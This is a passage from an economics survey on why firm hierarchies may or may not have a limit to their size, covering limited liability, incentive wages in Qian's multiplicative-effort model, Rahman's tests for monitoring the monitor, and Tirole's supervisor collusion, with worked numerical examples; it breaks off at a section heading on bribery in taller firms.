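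Mookherjee describes limited liability as the central point of McAfee and McMillan's argument. They consider a chain with one productive worker at the end and a manager who is no better informed than the owner. That may be why he seems to describe their work in two different ways. In his 2009 chapter he calls it a model of organizational diseconomies of scale, but in his 2006 survey, which also covers their paper, he writes that explicit models of costs that grow with the scale of the firm "are still awaited". Both descriptions are defensible, because treating a longer chain as a bigger firm requires a further assumption, as the table shows.

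### An advance fee removes the loss

The owner can avoid the whole loss if she can charge the manager for his position. She promises him the full value of the job, 1, if it gets done. He now faces her problem, so he offers the worker 0.5, as she would have, and expects to earn 0.25. She charges him that 0.25 in advance, so he breaks even on average and she earns what she would have earned without him.

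This works at any depth. With two managers, the upper one passes the full promise of 1 down to the lower one, collects a fee of 0.25 from him, and hands it to the owner. With twenty managers, the promise and the fee pass through all twenty, and the owner still earns 0.25.

The manager nearest the worker pays a fee of 0.25 in advance and loses it half the time, when the worker turns down the offer. The other half of the time, he comes out 0.25 ahead. Limited liability rules out the loss, so it also rules out the fee. Without an advance payment, the owner gets 0.125.

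Managers with some money of their own fall in between. If the manager can put up 0.0625, the owner can keep her promise at 0.5 and charge him everything he expects to earn. Her payoff rises to 0.1875, which recovers half the loss. The loss therefore depends on how much a manager can afford to stake relative to the value of what he runs, so the effect of limited liability is a matter of degree.

A risk-averse manager causes a similar problem. He could pay the fee, but he would want compensation for the chance of losing it. Mookherjee reports that Faure-Grimaud and Martimort replaced limited liability with risk aversion in 2001 and again found delegation to a manager costly, though the details differ.

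### When delegation costs nothing

Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, worked out when an owner can delegate contracting and do as well as if she contracted with everybody herself. In the basic case, she deals with one supplier, who does part of the work and contracts with another supplier for the rest. He can hurt her by keeping too much of the work, because his rent grows with the amount he produces, and by adding a margin to subcontracting costs that she cannot see.

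Mookherjee's 2006 survey lists the conditions under which she can prevent both:

- She can observe either how much the first supplier produces himself or how much he pays the other one.
- He signs his contract with her before he communicates with the other supplier.
- He is indifferent to risk, and there is no floor on what he can end up with.

Melumad and colleagues find that the monitoring and the order of contracting are generally necessary as well as sufficient.

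The observation lets the owner correct how the first supplier divides the work. The scheme is easiest to see when every cost from zero up to some maximum is equally likely. The owner pays the first supplier half of his division's profit, meaning revenue minus what he pays the other supplier, and he bears the whole cost of his own work. An hour of his own work is therefore worthwhile to him only if it brings in at least twice what it costs him. The owner wants him to apply the same rule, because to get slightly more work out of someone whose cost she doesn't know, she has to raise the price, and she then pays the higher price in all the cases where he would have worked for less. In the one-worker example, her expected payment is *x*², which rises at a rate of 2*x*. The supplier therefore contracts out as much as she would have.

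The other conditions deal with what the intermediary learns from the supplier below him. If he signs before learning that supplier's costs, he knows no more about them than the owner does, and the owner can use an advance charge to take away what he expects to earn from learning them. If he learns the costs before signing, he can turn the contract down whenever they are high, so the owner cannot collect the charge. Signing late therefore protects him from bad outcomes, much as limited liability does.

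The observation matters less when the two suppliers' inputs are useless without each other, because the manager then has no choice about how to divide the work. He will still want to produce more than the owner wants, since he regards his rent as income and she regards it as a cost. Mookherjee suggests this may be one reason managers build empires. One remedy in the literature is for the owner to set the quantity herself and delegate only the contracting.

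Mookherjee and Reichelstein later extended the scheme to hierarchies with any number of layers and branches. Contracts go down first, with each manager signing before he makes offers to the people below. Cost reports then come up, and each manager adds up his subordinates' reports and passes on a single number. Production targets go back down. However deep the hierarchy, the owner earns as much as if she had contracted with everyone directly, provided that the conditions above hold at every layer, production divides into stages that match the organization chart, and each plant has constant returns to scale. Mookherjee compares the construction to Calvo and Wellisz's replication argument, and like that argument it implies no limit to the hierarchy's size.

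In these models, whether firm size has a limit depends on limited liability, so it matters who has it. Mookherjee thinks that managers in firms are likely to be risk-averse and short of money, and that the costless case fits better where a government buys from large, well-funded corporations. His description of managers seems right for a department head whose unit's budget is many times her savings. His view also implies that a firm might get around the limit by turning its divisions into separately financed companies, though a chain of contractors is arguably no longer one firm.

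### Whether random checks could undo the loss

The loss does not arise in Calvo and Wellisz's setting because the owner contracts with everyone. In an alternative setting, managers do the hiring, and the owner occasionally finds out what a manager actually offered the person below him.

The principal tells the manager to offer the worker a price *t* and pays the manager *t* if the job gets done, so an obedient manager earns nothing on the job itself. With probability *q* she checks his offer. He gets a prize if he offered *t* and forfeits his margin if he offered less. A manager who cheats does best by offering *t*/2, which earns him (1 − *q*)*t*²/4 on average, so the expected prize must be at least that large.

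If she checks 1% of the time, her best price is about 0.40 and the prize has to be about 4, four times the value of the job. She pays it so rarely that it costs her only 0.04 on average. Her profit is 0.20, compared with 0.125 without checks and 0.25 without a manager.

Each additional manager reduces the owner's profit, but by less than the one before. A manager's gain from cheating halves with each step away from the worker, because when he cheats, everyone below him cuts their offers too and the job hardly ever gets done. If the owner checks every manager with the same 1% probability and pays the prizes herself, she earns 0.182 with two managers and 0.174 with three, and her profit never falls below 0.167 however many she adds. With a workplace cost of 0.05, every job stays profitable, so the firm in the table no longer has a best size.

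Random checks can therefore remove the limit, but some loss remains because of limited liability. If the owner could fine a cheating manager about 6, she would need no prizes, and checks on 1% of managers would bring her back to 0.25. A fine deters cheating as well as a prize does, without requiring her to pay extra to managers who obey.

The scheme works only if managers value a 1% chance of winning 4 at 0.04, the owner is willing to pay the prizes, and the checks reveal what was offered, which they may not if the manager and the worker agree on a story. The owner must also be able to check and reward managers far below her. If she can make only a fixed number of checks, the prizes must grow in proportion to the number of managers. The scheme is much closer to Calvo and Wellisz's firm, where everyone's pay comes from the owner, than to a chain in which each person deals only with the next.

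### Other premises behind the limit

The manager in the example knows as little about the worker's cost as the owner does. If he knew it exactly, he would offer exactly that amount, and the job would get done whenever the cost was below the owner's promise. She would promise 0.5 and earn 0.25, the same as without a manager. In a longer chain, only the managers who have to guess reduce her profit. Owners usually hire managers because they are closer to the work and know more about it, so assuming that the manager is equally ignorant probably exaggerates the loss.

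Limited liability is also not enough to produce the loss. The owner must lack information about costs, not only about effort. Mookherjee reports that Baliga and Sjöström studied delegation in 1998 when effort is hidden, limited liability applies and collusion is possible, and found that delegating to one of the workers does as well as contracting with everyone directly in a wide variety of circumstances, though not all.

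Scale may weaken the effect too. The single job in the example is risky, but a manager who runs 10,000 such jobs, with costs that vary independently, faces almost no risk. Suppose the owner promises him 1 for each finished job and deducts 2,400 from the total. He offers each worker 0.5, about half accept, and he earns about 2,500 before the deduction, with a standard deviation of about 25. His earnings would fall short of 2,400 about once in 30,000 times. The owner gets 2,400 of the 2,500 she could have earned by dealing with every worker herself, compared with 1,250 if she pays him only per job. The manager doesn't have to put up any money in advance.

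That calculation depends on the workers' costs being independent. If they rise together, because of a hard winter or a badly designed product, the manager will fall short and the owner can't collect. McAfee and McMillan's limit is therefore most plausible for firms where a few large uncertainties affect everyone in a unit and only the people close to the work know about them.

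## Supervisor effort that directly affects output

In the replication argument, idle supervisors raise the firm's costs but leave each production worker's output unchanged. In Qian's 1994 model, a lapse in effort at any layer instead directly lowers the output of everyone below, so lapses multiply down the hierarchy as control loss does in Williamson's model. Unlike Williamson's firm, Qian's can reduce these lapses by paying for more effort. Reviewers disagree about whether the model yields a finite optimal size, which depends on how cheaply the firm can push people near the top toward full effort.

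### How the model works

In Mookherjee's account of the model, a firm with *n* layers of employees earns

revenue = *P* × *N* × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ

Here *N* is the number of production workers, *a*ₙ is the share of full effort they give, and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ₋₁ are the efforts of the layers above them. Everyone in a layer gives the same effort. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, revenue is just *P* × *N* × *a*ₙ. If five layers of employees all work at 90% of full effort, Calvo and Wellisz's firm gets 90% of its full-effort revenue, and Qian's gets 59%.

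Pay follows the incentive-wage rule, except that the cost of effort now depends on how much effort the firm requires. If effort *a* costs an employee *v*(*a*) and her supervisor's span is *s*, her wage is *s* × *v*(*a*).

When effort is all or nothing, every *a* equals one and the model has no size limit. The dispute is about another version Qian studies, in which effort can be any share of full effort and *v*(*a*) grows without bound as *a* approaches one. No wage can then induce full effort, so each layer loses some output.

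Qian lets the firm choose efforts, wages, spans and the number of layers, and finds that effort and pay both fall from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom. As the hierarchy expands without improvement in technology, production workers work and earn less while top managers work harder and earn more, so pay becomes more skewed. Zou (2025), in *Dynamic Hierarchies and Organizational Capital*, also finds that pay declines with distance from the top, in a model where the owner builds the firm's organisational capital over time.

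According to Goubko and Mishin, Qian also shows that the best span is always greater than *e*, about 2.71. This number probably arises because Qian, as Chen notes, treats the number of layers as continuous, so that a firm could have 3.4 of them. If effort is the same everywhere, the wage bill per production worker in such a firm is *v* × *s*/ln *s*, where ln is the natural logarithm, which is lowest at a span of *e*. (With whole layers, the wage bill is lowest at a span of 2.) In Qian's model an extra layer also reduces output, so the firm prefers fewer layers and wider spans than it would if it only minimized wages.

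### Three readings of the result

Mookherjee concludes that the model limits firm size. He argues that nobody can work at full effort, so every layer's effort stays some distance below it. The product of the efforts then shrinks toward zero as the firm adds layers, and revenue per production worker shrinks with it. But he does not think this explains why firms are limited in size. The limit comes entirely from control losses that "remain unexplained", because the model gives no reason why a supervisor's effort should affect output except through the people she supervises. He adds that managers may do things besides supervise, but the model does not include those activities.

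Goubko and Mishin read the same paper the opposite way. They report that Qian proves profit is a concave, increasing function of firm size, so each additional worker raises profit, but by less than the one before. They conclude that he agrees with Beckmann that loss of control cannot limit a firm's growth.

Chen says in a footnote that Qian takes firm size as given. The firm has a fixed amount of capital and uses it in fixed proportion to labour, so a firm with 1,000 machines and one worker per machine has 1,000 production workers however it organises its managers. If the firm could choose its capital, its size would be infinite. Chen credits this point to Meagher (2003), *Generalizing incentives and loss of control in an optimal hierarchy*. In an earlier version of the footnote, Chen writes slightly more cautiously that size is given "in some sense".

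The fixed capital helps to explain how reviewers could disagree about a published theorem. The firm in Qian's model chooses its number of layers, but because its number of production workers is fixed, it is choosing only how to arrange the managers above them. It can have many layers with narrow spans or few layers with wide ones, and the best arrangement will have a finite number of layers whether or not the firm would like to be bigger. It is easy to mistake this choice for a choice of size. Qian's abstract describes what happens to effort and pay as the hierarchy expands and does not mention a best size.

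Meagher's own summary doesn't quite match Chen's account. He makes the size of the hierarchy endogenous and lets management technology vary. He predicts that better information technology produces larger hierarchies, which he says fits published histories of the modern corporation. A hierarchy can only become larger if it was finite. So the infinite size presumably arises when only the choice of capital in Qian's model is changed, and something else in Meagher's extension must keep the hierarchy finite.

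Goubko and Mishin's reading is compatible with Chen's, because a firm that can choose its size has no reason to stop growing if profit always rises with size. Mookherjee's reading conflicts with both. His argument is the only one of the three that readers can check without Qian's mathematics, because it rests on a claim about multiplying many numbers less than one.

### When many small losses add up to a limit

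Mookherjee is right that nobody in the model gives full effort, but it doesn't follow that effort stays some fixed distance below full effort. If full effort is 1, efforts of 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on, with each gap half the previous one, never reach 1 but get as close to it as you like.

An employee's shortfall is the gap between her effort and full effort. The product of the layers' efforts stays above some positive number, however many layers there are, if and only if the shortfalls have a finite sum. If that sum is *S*, the share of output that survives is at least 1 − *S*, because the combined loss can't exceed the sum of the shortfalls. So if the shortfalls above some layer add up to less than one, the layers above it can't destroy all the output. The surviving share is also at most *e*⁻ˢ, which goes to zero if *S* grows without limit.

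An invented example, not taken from Qian or his reviewers, shows how much this matters. Let the span be 4 at every layer and let the cost of effort be *c* × *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 9*c* at an effort of 0.9, 19*c* at 0.95 and infinite at 1. The owner always gives full effort, and a production worker's output is worth 200*c* if everyone else does too.

Suppose that everyone's effort is 0.9. Every employee then earns 4 × 9*c* = 36*c*, and the wage bill per production worker levels off at 48*c*. Revenue per production worker falls by a tenth with each layer. Suppose instead that production workers give 0.9 but the shortfall from 1 halves with each layer up, so that their supervisors give 0.95, the managers above them 0.975, and so on.

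| Layers of employees | Revenue per production worker, effort 0.9 everywhere | Total profit | Revenue per production worker, shortfall halving | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180*c* | 576*c* | 180*c* | 576*c* |
| 5 | 118*c* | 72,000*c* | 164*c* | 94,000*c* |
| 12 | 56*c* | 142 million *c* | 163*c* | 1.5 billion *c* |
| 13 | 51*c* | 190 million *c* | 163*c* | 5.9 billion *c* |
| 14 | 46*c* | −603 million *c* | 163*c* | 23.6 billion *c* |

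With equal effort everywhere, total profit peaks at 13 layers, and the next layer turns it into a large loss. If the effort shortfall instead halves from one layer to the next, the shortfalls never add up to more than 0.2, and revenue per production worker never falls below 162*c*. Wages rise toward the top, but the wage bill per production worker stays below 75*c* at any height. Each production worker therefore brings in at least 87*c* of profit, and each added layer multiplies the number of production workers by four, so total profit has no peak.

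The best size of the firm with equal effort depends heavily on the price of output. If a production worker's full output is worth 100*c* instead of 200*c*, that firm is most profitable at six layers and 4,096 production workers. The firm with halving shortfalls still has no best size at the lower price, because its revenue per production worker is more than 81*c* and its wages are less than 75*c*.

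In these figures, as in Mookherjee's account, the chance of catching a shirker depends only on the span. If supervisors who work less also check less, wages must rise to compensate. But in the second case every supervisor's effort is at least 0.95, so the wage bill stays below 79*c* and nothing important changes.

The limit to firm size vanishes only if the shortfall from full effort shrinks fast enough up the hierarchy for its sum across layers to stay finite. Suppose the shortfall is 0.1 for production workers, 0.1/2 for their supervisors, 0.1/3 one layer higher, and so on. Effort approaches one, but the sum 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) grows without bound, so the firm has a finite optimal size. Because the sum grows very slowly, that size is about 35,000 layers, too large for the limit to matter to any actual firm.

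### Why effort near the top is cheap

The second pattern of effort was chosen to make the sum finite, but the firm in this example would also want a pattern like it.

Raising a production worker's effort from 0.9 to 0.95 increases her output by 5.6% and requires raising her wage from 36*c* to 76*c*. The same increase in effort by a manager five levels above the production workers also requires a raise of 40*c*, but it increases the output of all 1,024 production workers below her by 5.6%. Her raise therefore costs 0.04*c* per production worker.

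The benefit of a given improvement is the same at every layer, in proportion to output, while its cost per production worker falls by a factor of four with each step up. So the firm will push effort further at each higher layer until the extra cost catches up. With this cost function, reducing a small shortfall becomes about four times as expensive whenever the shortfall halves. The best shortfall therefore roughly halves with each step up, and more generally shrinks by about the square root of the span. A firm that chooses its efforts to maximise profit, with the span still fixed at 4, looks like this:

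| Layers of employees | Production workers' effort | Production workers' pay | Top managers' pay | Profit per production worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.859 | 24.3*c* | none | 147*c* |
| 2 | 0.853 | 23.2*c* | 48*c* | 122*c* |
| 3 | 0.850 | 22.6*c* | 96*c* | 110*c* |
| 13 | 0.846 | 22.0*c* | 98,000*c* | 98*c* |

In the tallest firm, the production workers' supervisors exert effort of 0.92, the managers above them 0.96, and the next two layers 0.98 and 0.99. Profit per production worker levels off just below 98*c*, so total profit keeps rising with every layer. Letting the firm also choose its spans could only raise profit.

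The example reproduces what Qian reports. Effort and pay fall from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom, and as the firm grows, production workers work and earn a little less while the people at the top work harder and earn much more. The example also fits Goubko and Mishin's description of a concave, increasing profit. Going from one layer to two adds about 114*c* of profit for each extra production worker, and going from two to three adds about 106*c*. So Qian's finding that top managers work harder as the hierarchy expands is, if anything, evidence against the bound on effort that Mookherjee's argument needs, though it isn't proof, since effort could rise with every layer and still level off below one.

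The 13-layer firm has four top managers above 67 million production workers, and each of these managers earns about 4,500 times as much as a production worker. Pay in the upper layers doubles with each step up, which is well below the span of 4, so rising pay does not limit the firm's size.

Doubling pay for every fourfold increase in unit size implies an elasticity of 0.5, above the range that Goubko and Mishin cite for real firms. But firm size can also be unlimited at observed pay gaps. Suppose the elasticity is 0.3, the middle of that range. Pay in the upper layers then rises by about 52% per step, and the shortfall, starting from 0.1, shrinks by about a third with each step up. Per production worker, revenue stays above 147*c* and the wage bill below 60*c*. Real managers may earn more for reasons that have little to do with effort, so this only shows that pay gaps of the observed size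 could be large enough to remove the limit.

### What would keep effort below a ceiling

For Mookherjee's conclusion to hold in general, something has to stop the firm from paying for ever-higher effort near the top. Several things could do this, some more plausible for an actual firm than others.

The simplest case is a hard ceiling on effort. Suppose no pay can raise anyone's effort above 0.9. Then a firm with a span of 4 can't make a profit with 39 or more layers, however it sets everyone's effort. At that size, less than 2% of output gets through the layers above the production workers, and even the cheapest unit of a production worker's effort costs the firm more than it brings in, which is at most 4*c*. So there must be a best size below 39 layers.

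A hard limit on firm size makes most sense when the loss at each layer comes from something other than low effort. For example, a higher wage may do little to remove the errors that Williamson describes, which arise when messages are passed from one layer to the next. If such errors cause a fixed part of the loss at each layer, firm size is limited for Williamson's reason rather than because of incentives.

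A ceiling on pay also limits effort. If nobody may earn more than the 36*c* needed for an effort of 0.9, the result is again the firm that peaks at 13 layers. But the cap has to be tight to matter. If the firm with halving shortfalls can pay its managers up to 1,000 times the production workers' 36*c*, the shortfall near the top can't go below about 0.0001, and the firm's best size is roughly 7,000 layers.

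The cost of effort may also rise faster than in the example. Suppose that an employee's cost of effort grows exponentially with the inverse of her shortfall. Halving the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.05 then multiplies the cost by about 22,000 instead of by two. With a span of 4, the firm can't let the wage of someone *k* steps up grow faster than about 4ᵏ, or the wage bill per production worker would have no limit. At that wage, her shortfall is at least about 0.72/*k*. As the firm adds layers, the sum of these shortfalls grows without bound and revenue per production worker goes to zero. The size limit therefore returns even though effort in the upper layers approaches full effort. Qian's assumption that full effort is infinitely costly is not enough to determine whether firm size has a limit, because that also depends on how quickly the cost grows as effort approaches full effort.

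Finally, the job may get harder toward the top. In the example, an effort of 0.95 is no harder for a chief executive than for a foreman. Goubko and Mishin's model drops this assumption but shares Qian's other key ingredients, since managers' efforts multiply and full effort is infinitely costly. Revenue in their model depends on the logarithm of output, which turns the product of efforts into a sum, so the losses at each layer add up directly in profit. In their model too, the limit depends on whether managers' effort falls toward the top.

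In the example, suppose that each step up the hierarchy multiplies the cost of any given effort by some factor, because the manager has a larger and more complicated unit to control. If that factor is 2, the best shortfall still shrinks by about 30% per step and the firm has no size limit. If it reaches 4, the same as the span, a manager's higher cost exactly cancels the advantage of having more people under her, so the shortfall stops shrinking and the firm has a best size. The limit therefore requires the difficulty of managing a unit to grow at least in proportion to the number of people in it. Goubko and Mishin's estimates are well below this.

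### Should every layer count equally?

All of this assumes that efforts multiply, and Mookherjee objects that nothing in the model justifies the assumption. Managers could affect output directly in obvious ways. Mookherjee quotes the business historian Alfred Chandler, who describes executives allocating tasks, making equipment and materials available, and moving people around. If a plant manager forgets to order steel, the whole plant sits idle, however closely the foremen watch their workers. Goubko and Mishin defend multiplying efforts by citing Williamson's reasons for cumulative loss of control, but those reasons concern information more than effort.

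The equal weight on each layer's effort is harder to justify. In Qian's formula, a 10% shortfall in effort at any layer, from regional managers to production workers, reduces output by the same proportion. This seems wrong for a firm that can run for weeks on routine. Suppose instead that each layer has half the influence on output of the layer below, so that its effort enters the product raised to half the power. If everyone's effort is 0.9, output never falls below 0.9², or 81%, of its full-effort level. The firm in the example would then get at least 162*c* per production worker at a wage bill of 48*c*, and there would be no limit to its size, even though effort is the same at every rank.

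Top managers probably matter more than this when they decide what to produce, because everyone else carries out their decisions. But a firm then has a strong reason to pay these few people a lot for their effort, so effort again rises toward the top of the hierarchy, which removes the limit. Firm size is limited only if the upper layers' influence doesn't fade and higher pay can't shrink the shortfall in their effort.

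Later work on monitoring hierarchies has mostly left out the product of efforts across layers. In Chen and Suen's general treatment, which cites both Qian and Meagher, output in the monitoring example depends only on the number of production workers. Their method also requires each layer to interact only with adjacent layers, and the product violates this requirement because the value of a chief executive's effort depends on the effort of every layer below her. Chen and Suen assume a maximum number of layers, so their results show how a firm's shape changes with conditions, but not whether the firm has a best size.

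## Supervisors who must themselves be checked, and who may collude

The replication argument assumes that supervisors are as easy to check as production workers and that they report honestly. Several remedies for hidden supervisory effort work in a firm of any size. Collusion, in which a supervisor privately agrees to hide evidence about a subordinate, is a more serious threat to the argument. Whether it gives the firm a finite optimal size depends on whether independent second checks of the same work become rarer as the hierarchy adds levels.

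### Judging supervisors by the work below them

A superior who cannot observe supervision can still look at what the supervisor's workers produce. *On Control Losses in Hierarchies* (Datta 1996) surveys models of this kind. According to its abstract, a firm can easily grow without limit when superiors can monitor effort directly, but growing past a certain size is "more difficult" when the firm must pay supervisors according to the quality of work on the shop floor. Mookherjee reads the article more optimistically, writing that the replication argument still applies under plausible assumptions. A second abstract, in a library database, seems closer to Mookherjee's reading but is too loosely worded to settle the matter.

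The two readings are compatible, since growth can become harder without having a limit. An invented example shows what the plausible assumptions might be. Each superior has time to check one production worker per period, in the unit of one of her *s* direct subordinates. If a supervisor neglects her workers, each notices and slacks off with probability δ, and otherwise keeps working out of habit.

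A production worker, whose supervisor checks him directly, needs an incentive wage of *sc*. His supervisor needs *sc*/δ, because a look at one of her workers exposes her neglect only with probability δ. A manager one layer up needs *sc*/δ², because his neglect shows in the work only after it has made supervisors, and then their workers, careless. Pay therefore rises by a factor of 1/δ with each step up, and by the earlier threshold for rising pay, the firm has no optimal size if 1/δ is smaller than the span. With a span of 5 and δ at one half, pay doubles at each step, and the wage bill per production worker levels off at 8.3*c*, compared with 6.25*c* when superiors can see supervision directly. With the same span, the firm has a finite optimal size if δ is one fifth or less.

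Random monitoring makes a low δ likely. Employees who cannot tell when they are being watched cannot easily tell when their supervisor has stopped checking. If the incentive wage keeps everyone working, even a supervisor who checks every day never catches anybody, so her workers notice no difference when she stops and they keep working. Their work then reveals nothing about whether she is checking, at least until some of them shirk and discover that nothing happens.

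### Supervisors who check one another

Another remedy is to have supervisors check one another. Mookherjee describes a 1999 working paper by Masatoshi Tsumagari in which supervisors' areas overlap and the owner compares each supervisor's reports with her neighbours'. The firm can then grow by adding supervisors at the same layer, and under reasonable conditions its size has no limit. According to the second abstract of Datta's article, all the models surveyed there give every employee a single boss for modelling convenience, an assumption that Tsumagari's model drops.

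Invented figures illustrate why size doesn't matter here. Two supervisors from adjacent areas each count the same worker's daily output, which is equally likely to be any number from one to ten pieces. The owner pays a supervisor only if her count matches her neighbour's. A supervisor who guesses will match one time in ten, so a wage of 1.11*c* makes counting worthwhile. If each supervisor covers ten workers and each worker has two supervisors, the firm needs one supervisor for every five workers. Supervision then costs 0.22*c* per worker, whether the firm has 50 supervisors or 50,000.

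The scheme works only if the supervisors report on something uncertain. If they report only whether the worker worked, and workers always do, both can say yes without looking. They could also agree to report five pieces of output every day. Someone must then compare all the reports.

### Paying monitors to find planted shirkers

If everyone works, a monitor has nothing to find, so the owner can arrange some shirking for her to detect. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, uses this idea to hold a monitor accountable for monitoring even when her observations are private and costly.

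An earlier draft under the same title, Rahman (2010), begins with a restaurant example. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to compare the till with the night's bills and report any mismatch. If she pays him only for reporting a mismatch, or only for reporting none, he will give the paid answer without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count. Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob then has to count to know which answer will earn him his wage.

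This wage can be expensive. If Ann takes money on one night in ten, Bob can get paid nine times in ten by always reporting that the till is fine, so his wage must be ten times the cost of counting. Rahman's more general contract, for a monitor and a worker, costs much less because it pays different amounts for different correct answers. The owner secretly tells the worker either to work, with probability μ, or to shirk, and the monitor has to find out which. If her effort costs *c*, she gets *c*/μ for correctly reporting work, *c*/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting shirking, and nothing for a wrong report.

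| Share of periods with a secret order to shirk | Pay for correctly reporting work | Pay for correctly reporting shirking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11*c* | 10*c* |
| 2% | 1.02*c* | 50*c* |
| 1% | 1.01*c* | 100*c* |

An honest monitor earns 2*c* on average in each row and spends *c* on effort, which leaves *c*. A monitor who always reports work without looking also earns *c* on average, as does one who always reports shirking. Checking is therefore exactly as good as not checking, and slightly higher payments would make it strictly better.

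Real organisations run similar tests. Rahman's examples include the American airport security agency, which superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and retailers that hire mystery shoppers. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes images of known quality into the ones workers judge.

The owner loses the output of the workers she tells to shirk. She can make this loss as small as she likes by giving the order less often, but the reward for spotting the shirking must grow in proportion. If she can pay at most 50*c* for any one report, she has to order shirking at least 2% of the time. Rahman notes that a floor on pay alone does not change which outcomes the owner can achieve, because she can add a constant to every payment, but a floor and a ceiling together do. He also suggests that the owner might avoid the loss by asking the worker to do something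 harmless instead, like changing the colour of his socks.

### Whether the tests can be repeated at every layer

Checking monitors seems to lead to an infinite regress, because the monitor's monitor needs a monitor too. Rahman argues that if a monitor departs from her instructions in a way no test could reveal, leaving the pattern of reports unchanged whatever the workers do, her reports still expose shirking workers and the owner can let her carry on. The same applies to undetectable departures from that behaviour, and so on. If everyone has a finite number of choices, this sequence must reach a way of monitoring that the monitor cannot profitably abandon without detection. The contract deters departures that tests can reveal.

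The owner of a large firm may not need managers to watch her supervisors, because she can compare each supervisor's report with the secret order she gave the worker. The firm could then keep one layer of supervisors and grow by adding more of them to that layer, as Tsumagari's firm does. With a span of 5, a supervisor who earns 2*c* on average adds 0.4*c* to the cost of each production worker, whereas all the layers of supervisors in an infinitely tall firm with incentive wages together add 1.25*c*.

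If the owner wants managers anyway, she can repeat the tests at every layer by secretly telling some supervisors to skip their checks and rewarding managers who notice. The supervisors' workers do not know about the order, so they keep working. Under the production function in Calvo and Wellisz's model, if 2% of people at each layer are told to shirk, the firm loses 2% of its output, however many layers it has. In Qian's model, where each layer's effort multiplies the output of everyone below, 2% lapses at twenty layers would leave 67% of full output.

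The owner must give the secret orders herself or run a lottery that gives them. Rahman points out that the monitor cannot give the orders, because she would already know what the workers had been told to do. Someone who pays the rewards out of his own pocket cannot give them either, because he would disobey his own orders to avoid paying. If the firm grows too large for one person to send all the orders, the owner needs deputies. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, calls Rahman's solution ingenious but notes that a corrupt deal between the person giving the orders and the worker would defeat it. Every deputy adds an opportunity for such a deal.

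The worker and monitor can cheat more directly if the worker tells the monitor what his orders were, since both can then shirk. Rahman proposes payments that make the worker unwilling to reveal his orders for free, but concedes that the two-person scheme cannot stop the monitor from buying the information. Rahman says a second worker would make it possible to deter such deals. The secret tests therefore remove the problem of unobservable supervision at any scale, but only if the people involved do not make private bargains.

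### When supervisors can take bribes

Jean Tirole brought private bargains into the theory of hierarchies. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), a working paper that preceded his better-known 1986 article, studies an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor and the worker can transfer money or other benefits to each other without the owner seeing. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen at a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their employees and that it was very hard to get information from them about their shops.

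In the 1986 model, which Mookherjee sets out in detail, a job is sometimes easy and sometimes hard, and only the worker knows which. When it is easy, he could work less and claim it was hard, so the owner has to pay him a rent to produce more. The owner hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof of how hard the job was and can hide this proof but not forge it. If the supervisor never takes bribes, a flat salary is enough to make her report honestly, and the owner avoids paying the worker's rent whenever the supervisor proves that the job was easy.

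Suppose a worker earns a rent of 10 when the job is easy. An honest supervisor who can prove that it was easy in one period out of four saves the owner an average of 2.5 per period. But the worker would pay up to 10 to keep the proof hidden, and a supervisor on a flat salary has no reason to refuse. To outbid the worker, the owner must pay the supervisor 10 for the proof. That uses up the whole saving in those periods, but the supervisor expects to earn an extra 2.5 per period, so the owner may be able to recover that amount by cutting the supervisor's salary.

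How much she can recover depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk.

- A supervisor who is indifferent to risk accepts a salary cut of 2.5, and collusion costs the owner nothing. Mookherjee compares this to selling her the firm.
- A risk-averse supervisor might value a one-in-four chance of 10 at only 1.2. The owner can then cut her salary by only that much and loses about half of the 2.5 she would have saved.
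- An infinitely risk-averse supervisor puts no value on the chance, so rewarding her for proof saves the owner nothing.

The owner can also reduce the temptation by paying the worker a smaller rent. If she halves it to 5, the cost of the supervisor's risk aversion falls from 1.3 to about 0.4 (assuming a standard exponential utility function). But the smaller rent also induces less effort, which is why Tirole's worker faces weaker incentives than he would with an honest supervisor. Mookherjee adds that a supervisor with a low enough outside option is worth hiring even if she is infinitely risk-averse, because she is willing to produce proof that the job was hard, which she and the worker both want the owner to see.

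Limited liability has the same effect as extreme risk aversion in this example. If the supervisor's salary is already at the floor, the owner cannot cut it to recover the rewards, so she pays 10 each time she saves 10.

Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, in *A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous Transaction Costs*, replaced Tirole's hard proof with soft information, such as an impression that a supervisor cannot document. They found that the optimal contract looks like the one in a simple model with hard proof. Their model derives the cost of making a collusive deal, which simpler models assume, from the amount at stake, the accuracy of supervision and the supervisor's risk aversion.

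The supervisor's evidence can also lose all its value. In an example in Tirole's working paper, a worker makes pieces that may be faulty, the owner sees only that the pieces arrive, and the supervisor counts the faults in a sample. Once the worker and supervisor can split their pay in private, they care only about their total pay. If that total falls as reported faults increase, they will underreport, and if it rises, they have no reason to avoid making faulty pieces, so the owner is better off without the supervisor. Tirole notes that this is an extreme case, because a supervisor becomes useful again if the owner can observe something else related to quality.

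Collusion may not require a bribe. Acemoglu (1994), in *Monitoring and Collusion*, considers an auditor who hides a manager's bad news because she wants him to hire her again. She does this only if the job pays more than she could earn elsewhere. Bonuses for honest reports raise her pay further above that level, so a flat fee and the threat of lawsuits deter her better. Acemoglu finds that this kind of collusion is more likely when the monitor is subordinate to the person she monitors. An ordinary supervisor has less reason to collude this way, since her workers cannot dismiss her.

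### Does bribery get worse in a taller firm?

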